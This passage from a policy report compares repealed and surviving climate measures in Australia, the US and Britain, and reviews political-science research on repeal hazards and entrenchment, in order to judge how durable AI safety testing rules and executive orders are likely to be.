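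Four cases are too few to establish which of these factors mattered. Even if each of the four factors (legal form, cross-party support, partisan content and cost to companies) had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and four cases could cover at most four of them. Including the liability directive as a fifth case would add at most one more. Cross-party support and low cost also tend to occur together, as in South Korea, since it is easier to agree on a law that requires little of anyone.

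The cases also influenced one another. Governments were watching the same American companies, pressure from Washington and race for investment, and several softened AI policy at about the same time, possibly for a single reason. Counting each case as independent evidence would exaggerate what we can learn from them.

None of these governments inherited a binding AI safety law that opponents had passed over its objections. In Canada, the Liberals stayed in power. In the European Union, the same Commission president proposed both the liability directive and its withdrawal. In South Korea, Lee's party had voted for the law. Only Britain's institute passed between rival parties, from the Conservatives to Labour, and Labour had wanted to make model testing stricter. These cases can show that safety measures fail or weaken without a partisan fight, but not how a binding measure would fare after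 a fight like the American one.

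## Climate packages that were repealed and the parts that survived

Governments have been passing and repealing climate packages for much longer than AI laws. In Australia in 2013 and the United States in 2025, a new government inherited a large climate program that it had opposed from the start, and each left part of the program in place.

### Australia's carbon price and green bank

In 2011 Australia's Labor government, which had no majority in either house of parliament, agreed on a climate package with the Greens. Its main part was a carbon price, which charged large polluters for each metric ton of greenhouse gas they emitted. The package also gave households tax cuts to cover higher bills. The conservative Coalition opposed the main bill, which passed the House of Representatives 74 to 72 and the Senate 36 to 32.

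The same deal produced the Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC), an A$10 billion public bank that lends to clean-energy projects, according to The Wire's *Double dissolution trigger over clean energy*. Labor also set up the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA), which funds newer technologies.

The Coalition won the September 2013 election after its leader, Tony Abbott, promised to "axe the tax" on carbon. His government introduced a package of 11 repeal bills, one of which would have closed the Clean Energy Finance Corporation (Parliament of Australia, *Clean Energy Finance Corporation (Abolition) Bill 2013*). But Labor and the Greens controlled the Senate until July 2014. They separated the corporation's abolition from the carbon price repeal and rejected it with help from two other senators (RenewEconomy, *CEFC saved in the Senate*). In March 2014 they also voted down the carbon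 price repeal (Parliament of Australia, *Bills discharged from the Senate Notice Paper*).

On June 18, 2014, the Senate voted against abolishing the bank for a second time, by 35 votes to 28 (HR Career's *Lines drawn, options passed in vote to kill anti-green bill*). Under Australia's constitution, two rejections at least three months apart let a prime minister call an election for every seat in both houses. Abbott waited for the new Senate instead.

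In that Senate the Coalition had 33 of 76 seats and needed 39 votes. The Guardian's *Double dissolution trigger provided by Senate rejection of bill to abolish CEFC* (2014) explained that it therefore needed six of the eight senators from outside the main parties. Three of the eight belonged to the mining tycoon Clive Palmer's party. Without them the Coalition could get at most 38 votes, and a tied vote fails.

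Palmer wanted the carbon price gone but said he would keep the bank. On July 10 he had his senators help defeat the carbon repeal, 37 votes to 35, because the government had left out penalties for energy companies that didn't pass their savings on to customers (*Blow for Australia government as carbon tax repeal fails* (2014)). The government agreed to the penalties, and the repeal passed a week later, 39 to 32. The socialist news site WSWS (2014) reported that the government also lost votes that week to abolish ARENA and to reverse some of the tax cuts.

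Senate procedure helps explain why the bank survived the repeal of the carbon price. Abbott needed Palmer's votes, and Palmer could vote on each item separately because the Senate had split the package. Partisan origin can't explain the difference, since both measures came from the same deal and the same narrow majority.

The two measures also faced very different opposition. The carbon price raised electricity bills, and Abbott had built a campaign against it. The bank made loans that borrowers had to repay, so closing it would have saved little money. By June 2014 it had about A$700 million in investments, and its partners had put in another A$1.8 billion (CEFC's *The future of the Clean Energy Finance Corporation* (2014)).

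Both surviving bodies still operate, though Abbott's ministers tried in 2015 to steer the bank away from wind farms and rooftop solar, and in 2016 the Coalition and Labor agreed to cut A$500 million from ARENA's future funding. After returning to power in 2022, Labor tightened emission limits on large industrial sites, using a scheme the Coalition had created, rather than bringing back the carbon price.

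### What Congress kept of the Inflation Reduction Act

Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) in August 2022 through budget reconciliation, with no Republican votes (*How the Inflation Reduction Act May Take a Similar Path*). The act combined clean-energy tax credits, grants and loans with a minimum tax on large corporations and measures to lower Medicare's drug costs.

Republicans cut many of the green tax credits in July 2025, in the budget act from which the Senate had just removed the moratorium on state AI laws. There had been good reasons to expect the credits to last. Driessen (2026), in *Were Green Tax Credits Doomed From the Start?*, notes that Congress rarely takes tax breaks away once granted, and that these seemed likely to win support from both businesses and consumers.

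In *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), the Congressional Research Service compares the two acts credit by credit. The table combines the report's figures, which run to 2033 or 2034 depending on the credit.

| Tax credit | What the 2025 act did | Effect on the federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended it for vehicles bought after September 30, 2025 | Saves $190 billion |
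| New clean power plants | Gave wind and solar until July 4, 2026 to start construction, or until the end of 2027 to start producing power. Kept full credit for other clean plants begun before 2033 | Saves $152 billion |
| Home solar and efficiency improvements | Ended it after 2025 | Saves $99 billion |
| Manufacturing of clean-energy parts | Shortened it for wind parts and critical minerals, added coal for steelmaking | Saves $49 billion |
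| Hydrogen | Moved the deadline to start construction forward by five years | Saves $6 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept it, with limits on foreign ties | None |
| Carbon capture | Raised payments for captured carbon that companies reuse | Costs $11 billion |
| Biofuels and other clean fuels | Extended it by two years, to the end of 2029 | Costs $26 billion |

The main tax credits for clean power, fuels and manufacturing kept about 60 percent of their estimated value, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Taking Stock of Energy and Climate Policy Since 2020* (2026). Buyers of electric cars and home solar panels lost their credits entirely. *Glass Half Full* (Bermel 2026) reports that Congress also rescinded the vast majority of the IRA's grant and loan programs.

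The IRA's partisan origin did not turn Republicans against everything in it. They judged its credits by technology, and nuclear power and carbon capture fared better than wind. Trump had mocked wind turbines and electric cars for years, while nuclear plants, ethanol producers and oil companies interested in carbon capture all had long-standing Republican support. Republicans also largely kept Medicare's new power to negotiate drug prices.

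The need for money can explain only part of this pattern. Republicans were looking for savings to offset tax cuts, and the vehicle credits were expensive. But Congress's tax analysts had estimated in 2023 that repealing the credit for existing nuclear plants would save about $25 billion over eight years, and Republicans took none of those savings.

### Did investment in Republican districts protect the credits?

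Biden's advisers designed the IRA to survive a change of power. They expected factories in Republican districts to lead local workers, companies and eventually members of Congress to defend the law. In December 2024 Biden said the investments were "so deeply rooted in the nation" that undoing them would be costly. The first half of the plan worked, since 85 percent of the investment was due to go to Republican districts (CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*).

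A month after Biden's speech, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans, including some of those 32, signed a letter defending the act's credits, and 14 of the signers repeated their support in May. Days later, the House passed its bill by a single vote. Thirteen of the 14 voted for it, and the other was absent (Inside Climate News, *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*).

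Republicans backed the bill even in the districts with the most to lose. They represented 17 of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment from the manufacturing credit, and all 17 members supported the bill, according to Olorunnipa in *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*.

Local investment may have influenced what members said more than how they voted. Of the 38 House Republicans who signed a rival letter demanding full repeal, only 10 had IRA projects in their districts. But most of the 38 also held very safe Republican seats, where a primary challenger is a greater threat than a Democrat, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the projects.

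The Senate was more responsive. A late draft included a surprise tax on wind and solar projects that relied on materials from countries such as China. *Last-gasp megabill negotiations eased assault on renewables* (Davidson, Cama and Portuondo, 2025) describes how Republican senators John Curtis of Utah, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, and Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst of Iowa removed the tax and won new projects a year to start construction. Fortune (2025) calls Iowa a top producer of wind power. The Senate then split 50–50 and Vice President Vance broke the tie, so Murkowski could have stopped the bill.

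The senators' gains were small compared with what the industry lost, but they are the best evidence that local interests gave the credits some protection. That protection came from a few legislators whose votes the leadership needed, rather than from the many members with factories in their districts.

Packaging also helped the repeal. The House debate was mostly about tax cuts, Medicaid and Trump's agenda, with little attention to energy. A Republican who wanted to save a battery factory had to vote against the whole bill. After the House vote, some House Republicans asked the Senate to change the energy provisions, in a letter published by Rep. Fitzpatrick's office. A separate bill to end the energy credits might well have failed, since Democrats would have opposed it and a handful of Republicans could have joined them.

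The pressure worked on both wings of the Republican Party. Conservatives such as Chip Roy of Texas threatened to block the final bill because it didn't cut the clean-energy credits enough, then voted for it after calls and meetings with Trump (The Texas Tribune (2025)).

### Why the new factories won so few defenders

In *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) examined whether the policies had won the public support Biden's advisers had hoped for. They surveyed 5,026 US adults in 2024 and compared those living near new clean-energy projects with those living farther away in the same state.

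Those living closest were about 6 percentage points more likely to have noticed a project, but no more likely to give Biden credit for it. The surveys can't rule out a small effect on credit, but they do rule out one larger than about 7 points.

Overall, 49 percent of respondents thought their governor was at least partly responsible for new projects, and 41 percent thought Biden was (DeSmith, in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*). Gazmararian and colleagues think this reflects what people heard. They collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects and found that governors commented on more of the projects than the Biden administration did. Companies gave credit widely, and Republican governors never credited Biden. Even Biden's officials mentioned the bipartisan infrastructure law of 2021 more often than the IRA, possibly because they didn't want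 to make projects in Republican states look partisan.

Attaching Biden's name to a factory might have turned Republicans against it, but without his name on it, residents had no reason to think that a change of president would affect their jobs.

In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd found the same gap in interviews near two Ford battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky. Most local leaders saw the jobs as very valuable but credited state incentives and expected the plants to go ahead whatever the federal government did. In December 2025 Ford announced that it was moving both plants away from electric vehicles and laying off many of the Kentucky workers.

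The plants also lacked local support because most of their future workers had not yet arrived, while neighbors who disliked the projects already lived there and could vote. In Marshall Township, Michigan, three candidates who campaigned against the incumbents' support for the Ford plant won by wide margins. In an earlier survey experiment led by Bergquist, job guarantees and union jobs made climate packages more popular. Respondents were judging descriptions of policies, and that popularity evidently didn't carry over to people living near the resulting plants.

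Neither Bergquist and Shepherd nor *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), which covers presidential, congressional and governors' races, found that IRA investment consistently helped or hurt Democrats in the 2024 election. Some earlier climate laws had worse electoral effects.

*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) examines "energy communities," areas with a history of fossil fuel production where the Inflation Reduction Act offered larger credits. Support for requiring a minimum share of renewable energy rose by 5 points there compared with other areas, but support for limiting carbon emissions did not change. Subsidies may therefore increase support for the industry that receives them without increasing support for climate rules in general.

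Even that shift came too late, or was too small, to affect the votes in Congress. An earlier or larger shift might not have changed them either. Half of Republicans in the survey by Gazmararian and colleagues thought green projects were good for the economy, but their representatives still cut the credits.

### The AIM Act and refrigerants

The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 is a climate law that passed with support from both parties and has not been repealed. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that can warm the climate hundreds of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The act cuts US production and consumption of HFCs in steps, to 15 percent of their earlier level by 2036.

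Senators John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, sponsored the original bill. Congress put its text in a large year-end spending bill, which the Senate passed 92 to 6 and Trump signed. Chemical and equipment makers had lobbied for the HFC phase-down. They had already developed substitutes, so a national phase-down would give them a market for those products and spare them a different rule in every state.

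According to the Sabin Center's *EPA Extends Compliance Deadlines and Weakens Coverage for HFC Regulations*, the act gives the EPA three jobs: cutting the supply of HFCs, managing the gases already in use, and restricting their use in particular products. In May 2026 the EPA weakened its product rules. According to Resnick's *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff*, it postponed deadlines for most kinds of commercial refrigeration by two to six years and dropped the deadline for installing older home air conditioners. The agency estimated that the delays would add emissions equal to 68 million metric tons of carbon dioxide by 2050.

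In the EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) fact sheet, officials blamed the Biden administration for "burdensome and unrealistic" deadlines. Several industry groups had already petitioned or sued over the old rule (Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026)), so the change seems to have been more than a routine partisan reversal. An industry can support a law and still oppose the agency's deadlines for complying with it.

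The EPA could not cancel the phase-down, because Congress had written the schedule into the statute. This limits how much the weaker rule can achieve. If supermarkets keep buying equipment that needs HFCs while the total supply shrinks, the gases will become scarce and expensive. HARDI, a trade group for distributors of heating and cooling equipment, warned that the extra demand would probably lead to new restrictions later (*EPA Publishes Changes to Technology Transitions Rule Including Warning of Future Restrictions* (2026)). The environmental group NRDC challenged the new rule in court on July 20 (*Petition for Review* (2026)).

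The AIM Act passed Congress as part of one of the largest omnibus bills ever, so being in a package evidently did it no harm. Both it and the National AI Initiative Act, which became law within days of it, already had support from both parties before Congress attached them to larger bills.

### The endangerment finding

The EPA relied on the Clean Air Act of 1970 to limit carbon dioxide from cars, since Congress has never passed a law telling it to do so. The act requires the agency to regulate air pollution from vehicles once it finds that the pollution endangers health or welfare. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. Two years later, under Obama, the EPA issued its endangerment finding, which concluded that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare.

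The finding became the legal foundation for most federal climate regulation, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Obama's EPA used it to set vehicle standards, Trump's first administration loosened them, and Biden's tightened them again. The finding stayed in place throughout those changes.

On February 12, 2026, the EPA rescinded its 2009 endangerment finding and, in the same rule, repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and engines (Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026)). Targeting the finding let opponents of climate regulation remove many rules at once, though it contained no social programs or other partisan items that could have provoked them. Rules that depend on one legal foundation can therefore be repealed together, like the parts of a single bill, even if different officials wrote them years apart.

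The rescission took effect on April 20, after health and environmental groups, states and some industry groups asked a federal appeals court in Washington to send it back to the EPA (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). The first suit, summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026), was filed on February 18. Twenty-four states and a dozen cities and counties sued together in March, according to Harvard EELP, an environmental law program.

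Much of the early dispute was about procedure. The EPA had argued that limiting vehicle emissions would be futile because it would hardly affect the climate. Challengers complained that the agency replaced the analysis supporting this claim after the public comment period had closed. On July 29, they asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo the analysis. Menton, a critic of the lawsuits, quotes their motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) and calls the request a stalling tactic. By mid-August, the court had not set a schedule for arguments on the main issues (Watts Up With That?, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026).

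If the courts rule only that the EPA used a poor procedure or weak evidence, a later administration can restore the finding or try again to remove it. If they rule that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover climate change, only Congress could bring the standards back. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) argues that Congress has built on the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases in later laws and never rejected it. But none of the five justices in the *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) majority are still on the Supreme Court, while three of the four dissenters are (*From Massachusetts to Major Questions* (2026)).

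The EPA's endangerment finding lasted 16 years without a climate statute, far longer than Biden's AI order. Repealing it took a full rulemaking and a court fight rather than just a president's signature. Biden's order might have been harder to remove if it had rested on a detailed scientific record and a Supreme Court ruling, but no statute gave the Commerce Department authority over AI like the EPA's authority over pollution under the Clean Air Act.

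### Britain's Climate Change Act

A Labour government proposed Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, the Conservatives supported it, and only a handful of members of the House of Commons voted against it. The act set a legally binding target for cutting emissions by 2050, required governments to adopt five-year limits along the way, and created an independent committee to advise them. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the target from an 80 percent cut to net zero, which means Britain must remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits.

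In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next election. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) disputed her reasons. *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (Barber, 2026), published by a left-wing site, reported that she went further in July 2026, saying that former members of Parliament and new candidates who supported net zero policies would not be welcome to stand. Such a rule would leave fewer Conservatives in Parliament willing to defend any part of the act.

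Some critics of Britain's net zero policy had helped run it. Andrew Griffith, who promised in October to cut taxes and climate rules, was once the Conservative government's Net Zero Business Champion (Holder (2026), in *Shadow Chancellor vows to axe red tape and taxes*). Claire Coutinho, a former energy secretary, argued in November that net zero "isn't working for Britain" (Watts Up With That?'s *"Energy is Prosperity" (Claire Coutinho speaks to the UK people)* (2026)).

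Packaging can't explain this change, because the act dealt only with climate policy. More likely causes are high energy prices after 2021, the tougher target, and competition from Reform UK, a party to the Conservatives' right that also rejects net zero. The near-unanimous vote in 2008 reflected the parties' views when the costs were distant, and it did not bind politicians who joined later and faced different voters.

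The act is still in force, however, and the Conservatives would need a majority in Parliament to repeal it. In the seventeen years between its adoption and the pledge, Britain set a series of emission limits and built a large offshore wind industry, which would remain after a repeal.

### What separated the survivors from the casualties

| Measure | Original support | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
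| Australia's carbon price | Labor and the Greens | Repealed in 2014 |
| Australia's green bank | Labor and the Greens | Operating |
| US credits for electric vehicles, wind and solar | Democrats only | Ended, or ending early |
| US credits for nuclear power and carbon capture | Democrats only | Kept or enlarged |
| AIM Act | Both parties and the industry | Phase-down in force, rules for products weakened |
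| Endangerment finding | The EPA under Obama | Rescinded, with lawsuits pending |
| UK Climate Change Act | Nearly everyone | In force, though the Conservatives promise repeal |

Cross-party support at the start seems to help a law last, since both laws that had it are still in force. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Australia's bank and the US nuclear credit survived without it. All the items in each of those packages had the same origin, so differences between the items must explain why only some survived.

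One difference between the parts that survived and those that were repealed is whether the new governing party already had good relationships with the industry that benefited. Republicans had these with nuclear companies and ethanol producers before the IRA. The factories built because of the IRA were too new for their owners to have formed similar relationships, even in Republican districts.

A swing vote was just as useful. Palmer saved the bank and Murkowski helped win the wind industry an extra year, because repeal could not pass without their support. This protection is partly luck. If the Coalition had won six more Senate seats in 2013, the bank would probably have closed, even with the same statute and borrowers.

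Measures were easier to attack when voters could see their costs. Abbott could point to the carbon price on an electricity bill, and British Conservatives blame net zero for expensive power. The AIM Act's costs are mostly hidden in the price of a new refrigerator or air conditioner, and the EPA's complaints about those costs led to looser deadlines rather than a campaign against the law.

These cases offer little support for the idea that partisan items cause the rest of a package to be repealed. Where governments had to go through a legislature, they repealed some parts and kept others. The clearest case of complete repeal, the endangerment finding, had no partisan items attached. Packaging did help the repealers in the US budget act, by forcing Republicans with local projects to choose between those projects and the rest of their party's program.

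### Where AI differs from climate policy

A rule on testing AI models doesn't build anything in anyone's district. If it works, its main benefit is preventing a cyberattack or a biological attack, and nobody can identify the people it saved. If local projects protect a law from repeal, as the case of the IRA suggests, such a rule should be unusually easy to repeal.

That disadvantage looks smaller given that the IRA's visible factories did not win it many votes either. Established companies with access to the governing party helped it more. For AI testing, these might include banks, power companies and software makers that want to hear about security flaws before hackers find them. Order 14409 allows some of them to become trusted partners with early access to new models. They would have a reason to defend that access, but less reason to defend public reporting or tests for biological weapons.

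The chemical companies that lobbied for the AIM Act could expect to sell more of their new refrigerants when the law restricted the old ones. An AI developer that supports mandatory testing gets no new product to sell, although, like the chemical companies, it may prefer one federal rule to many state ones.

AI's rapid change also makes long-term rules harder to write. Congress could write a 15-year schedule for HFCs because the gases will be the same in 2036 as they were in 2020, but an AI statute that fixed a computing threshold for 15 years would soon cover the wrong models. Lawmakers can let an agency update the details, but the EPA's changes to the HFC rules show how a later administration can use that freedom to weaken the rules. Companies also have less to lose from a repeal of AI rules. A manufacturer that has rebuilt its production line for a new refrigerant won't want to change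 it back, but an AI company can stop writing safety reports within a week.

Fast change can also revive a policy. Australia has gone 12 years without restoring its carbon price, despite record fires and floods, while Trump signed an order on testing frontier models about two months after the Mythos announcement. A new model can show officials a specific danger in a way that a gradual rise in temperature can't. An AI safety provision may therefore be more likely than a climate measure to return after a repeal, even if it is easier to repeal.

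## What research on repeal says about which measures last

Case studies of repealed AI and climate policies can't show how common repeal is, because few people write about laws that nobody tried to remove. Political scientists have followed much larger numbers of programs, statutes and executive orders over decades, and their results give rough odds of survival and some idea of what improves those odds. These studies don't focus on AI or directly test whether being in a package shortens a measure's life.

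### Hazard rates

Many of these studies use survival analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients live. Its central idea is the hazard rate, the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If a law faces the same hazard *h* every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

A law with a 5 percent chance of repeal each year has a 66 percent chance of lasting eight years, the length of two presidential terms (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). If the yearly chance of repeal is 10 percent, the chance of lasting eight years falls to 43 percent. Researchers often report proportional changes in this yearly risk, which they call the hazard, and those figures are easy to misread. A 30 percent lower hazard would reduce a 10 percent yearly risk to 7 percent and raise the chance of lasting eight years from 43 to 56 percent.

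In practice, the risk of repeal is rarely constant. Suppose an executive order faces a 1 percent risk in ordinary years and a 40 percent risk in the year when the presidency changes parties. Over eight years with one such change, it has a 56 percent chance of surviving, the same as a law with a steady 7 percent annual risk. But the order's supporters should worry almost entirely about one year, while the law's supporters have to defend it all the time.

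### Programs and statutes

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, political scientist Eric Patashnik summarized a 2010 study of how long federal programs last, by fellow political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. By his account, a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or turning into something else in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 60 to 66 percent of programs get through their first decade intact. The annual 4 to 5 percent includes major changes, so the chance of outright abolition is lower.

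Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead used old newspapers and reference books to list Congress's major repeals from 1877 to 2012. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), repeal was most likely when the majority party was ideologically unified and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority. Each condition had a larger effect when the other was present. For the Republicans who won both houses in the 1994 election, the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation rise in unity would increase the probability of repeal by 208 percent. For a party that had controlled both houses throughout the previous decade, greater unity had no effect.

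Repeal is still difficult. In a 2020 book, Ragusa and Birkhead compared every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeal bills were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies*, which describes that comparison, attributes the difference partly to vote trading. Sponsors of a new law can adjust it and add items until they have a majority, but a simple repeal can only restore the earlier policy. Laws also gain defenders over time, and the probability of repeal drops sharply after about ten years.

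Ragusa expected the Inflation Reduction Act to have a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024. Republicans avoided the weakness of a simple repeal by putting cuts to the act in the same bill as tax reductions their members wanted. Studies of repeal bills may therefore underestimate the risk to a law when its opponents can package cuts to it with measures they want.

Inertia also means that a measure that narrowly fails often doesn't get another chance for a long time. Among more than 800 state policies that went to close referendums since 1900, passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points.

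Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. They measured durability by whether Congress amended a law, which can strengthen it as well as weaken it. Their main measures of diversity were divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate. A law can pass with nearly everyone's support under either divided or unified government, so their result doesn't show that winning votes from the other party is useless. It does suggest that a compromise between rivals can leave both sides wanting to reopen it.

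### Executive orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) uses survival analysis to study executive orders between 1937 and 2013. According to Knowt study notes on the article, orders issued under divided government had a 20 percent lower risk of revocation, and orders based on recent statutes had a 30 percent lower risk. *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, also by Thrower, suggests that conflict with Congress leads presidents to issue higher-quality orders that more people can accept.

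When Lowande and Poznansky rechecked the data behind these estimates in *Executive Action that Lasts*, they found 65 orders listed under the wrong revoking president. Correcting the errors left the results broadly similar, but most effects could become positive, negative or statistically insignificant depending on which other variables the model included. The most reliable finding was that presidents tend to revoke orders by predecessors they disagree with.

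One order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23 percent of the revocations in the original data. It revoked more than 360 earlier orders, which the White House described as "obsolete or inactive." Like the succession orders on Trump's 2025 list, many of them had little policy left to reverse.

Lowande and Poznansky, using a simpler method, estimated that presidents revoke about 11 percent of the orders issued in the previous presidential term. A successor from the other party raised the chance by about 4.5 percentage points. The typical order therefore survives even a change of party, but Biden's AI order was not typical, because the Republican platform had promised to repeal it.

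Presidents may also have become more aggressive in revoking their predecessors' orders. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on changes to executive orders, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. In January 2025 Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one day. Estimates based on earlier presidents could therefore understate the risk that a new AI order will be revoked.

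According to the manuscript, presidents revoked 31 percent of orders and amended 21 percent between 1949 and 2013, with some overlap. Fewer than 1 percent of the amendments essentially rewrote an order. Rewriting an order takes time and requires agencies to agree on the new text, while revoking one is a yes-or-no decision.

A president can amend an order if they dislike one section, but will find it easier to revoke the whole order if they dislike most of it. If so, whether an order survives depends more on how much of it a successor dislikes than on whether it contains any partisan item. Trump's decisions to amend Biden's cybersecurity order and revoke the much broader AI order fit this explanation, though two cases can't establish the rule.

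### What makes a policy costly to reverse

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examined what happens to reforms after politicians and the public stop paying attention. Congress deregulated air travel in 1978 and later closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes. Airlines reorganized their networks, and new ones entered the market. Restoring regulation would have meant rebuilding the agency and disrupting companies that had adapted. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but it left the same congressional committees able to create new breaks, and they did. Patashnik concluded that reforms last when they change institutions and lead people to make investments that depend on the reforms.

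Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents less often revoke executive orders that use up or reassign government property or staff, for example by selling land or releasing secret documents. Presidents have revoked 21 percent of these orders, compared with 30 percent of others. In 2015 Obama recalled certain military equipment from police departments, and the Defense Department scrapped much of it. In Michigan, armored vehicles ended up as targets at a National Guard site. Trump's revocation of Obama's order in 2017 did not bring the vehicles back.

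Published knowledge is the nearest equivalent in AI. A new president can end a duty to report test results, but can't withdraw a testing method that companies and foreign governments have already copied. The reporting duty in Biden's order needed continuous enforcement, so it was much easier to reverse than NIST's published guidance.

Policies can also change who has political power, an effect known as policy feedback. Social Security is the standard example, because it gave millions of retired people a reason to organize against cuts. Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, uses a mathematical model to show how this can protect even a policy that a president could legally end at any time. In simplified form, the policy a new president will choose is

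*p* + *R* − *L*,

where *p* is the president's initial preference on a left-to-right scale, and *R* and *L* are the resources that right-leaning and left-leaning groups spend on influence. Suppose an existing order sits at −1 and a new president starts at 3. If the groups spend equally, the president still wants 3 and reverses the order. But if the order has made its supporters rich enough to outspend their opponents by 4, the president now prefers −1 and leaves it alone.

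Foster's main example is cannabis. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal law against people who followed their state's cannabis rules. Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, formally ended that policy in January 2018, but two years later there was no evident return to enforcement. By then the industry had grown and gained political allies.

In the model, statutes may also seem to last longer than orders because strong groups can get a law through Congress and later defend it, while weak groups settle for an order and later fail to save it. If strong groups kept 90 percent of their statutes and weak groups kept 60 percent of their orders, statutes would look much safer even if legal form made no difference. Biden imposed a reporting duty by order when Congress had not passed one, so the duty may have been vulnerable partly because its support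 was weak. Foster accepts that statutes may also be harder to reverse for legal reasons.

The Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health insurance law, shows that the two processes can occur in one package. Scheffler (2024) describes the law's "ghosts," major provisions that Congress or the courts removed or cut back while the rest survived. For example, Congress repealed a tax on expensive employer health plans in 2019, before it took effect. Scheffler attributes some of these losses to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs," in which choices that help a law pass also make it easier to undo.

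A long delay before a rule starts can win votes from nervous lawmakers, but it can also make the rule easier to repeal, because nobody has yet benefited from it or paid to comply. Colorado legislators, for example, postponed the state's AI law and then replaced it before it took effect.

### Applying the research to AI safety measures

The table shows how well the research supports seven features that might make an AI safety measure last.

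| Feature | Basis | Application to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A statute instead of an order | Data, though stronger supporters may explain part of the difference | A president could not have ended a statutory reporting duty by signature |
| Votes from both parties | Mixed data, some favorable cases | The National AI Initiative Act had them, but it puts few duties on companies |
| Separability from disliked provisions | Cases, and data on how presidents amend orders | Officials chose to edit NIST's risk framework instead of withdrawing it |
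| Dedicated funding | Mostly inference | A testing center can lose its money without losing its legal basis |
| Expert staff | Preliminary evidence on executive orders | Testers are hard to replace but free to leave |
| Company investment in compliance | Theory | Testing costs recur with each new model |
| Links to allied governments | Inference | Partners can object but have no vote |

Congress can weaken a program by withholding money, which takes much less political effort than repealing it. Fees on AI developers could make a testing center less dependent on annual budgets, but they would also give developers a reason to want it closed.

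Thrower cites preliminary evidence from Andrew Rudalevige that executive orders last longer when agencies have spent more time working on them, but leaves open whether orders from agencies with more expertise also last longer. Experienced staff probably make closing an AI testing center harder to justify, because a later government would struggle to hire them again. This protection is weak if officials can move the staff to other offices or companies can offer them higher salaries.

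Shavell (2008) argues that past compliance with a rule reduces the benefit of changing it. If the rule changes, a factory that has already installed one kind of pollution filter has to pay for a second kind, but society gains only the second filter's added benefit over the first. Rules should therefore be more stable than they would be if no one had already complied.

This discourages repeal more when more of the cost comes at the start. Suppose complying with a rule for ten years costs a company $20 million. If the company spends $15 million of that on equipment in the first year, repeal soon afterward saves it only $5 million. If it spends only $1 million on setup and the rest on testing new models, repeal saves it $19 million. AI testing is closer to the second case, so past spending gives developers little reason to defend a testing rule. The independent auditors in Trump's September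 accord might have a stronger motive, because they could build businesses around repeated tests.

In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested models before their release. Such cooperation makes it more awkward for a government to close its institute, but it can also carry political pressure from one country to the other, as may have happened when Britain narrowed its institute's remit. Close ties with a foreign partner are therefore most useful when that partner's politics are stable.

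### The cost of durability

Making a measure hard to repeal is useful only if the measure works well. Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective, although politicians often give that reason. Congress could therefore leave an AI rule with an outdated computing threshold in force for years, then repeal it for partisan reasons along with better rules.

Making a policy hard to repeal is also open to a democratic objection, because people who vote for a candidate promising to end a policy reasonably expect it to end if that candidate wins. Whatever the merits of the AI reporting duty, if Biden had made it impossible to remove, he would have taken the decision away from the voters of 2024.

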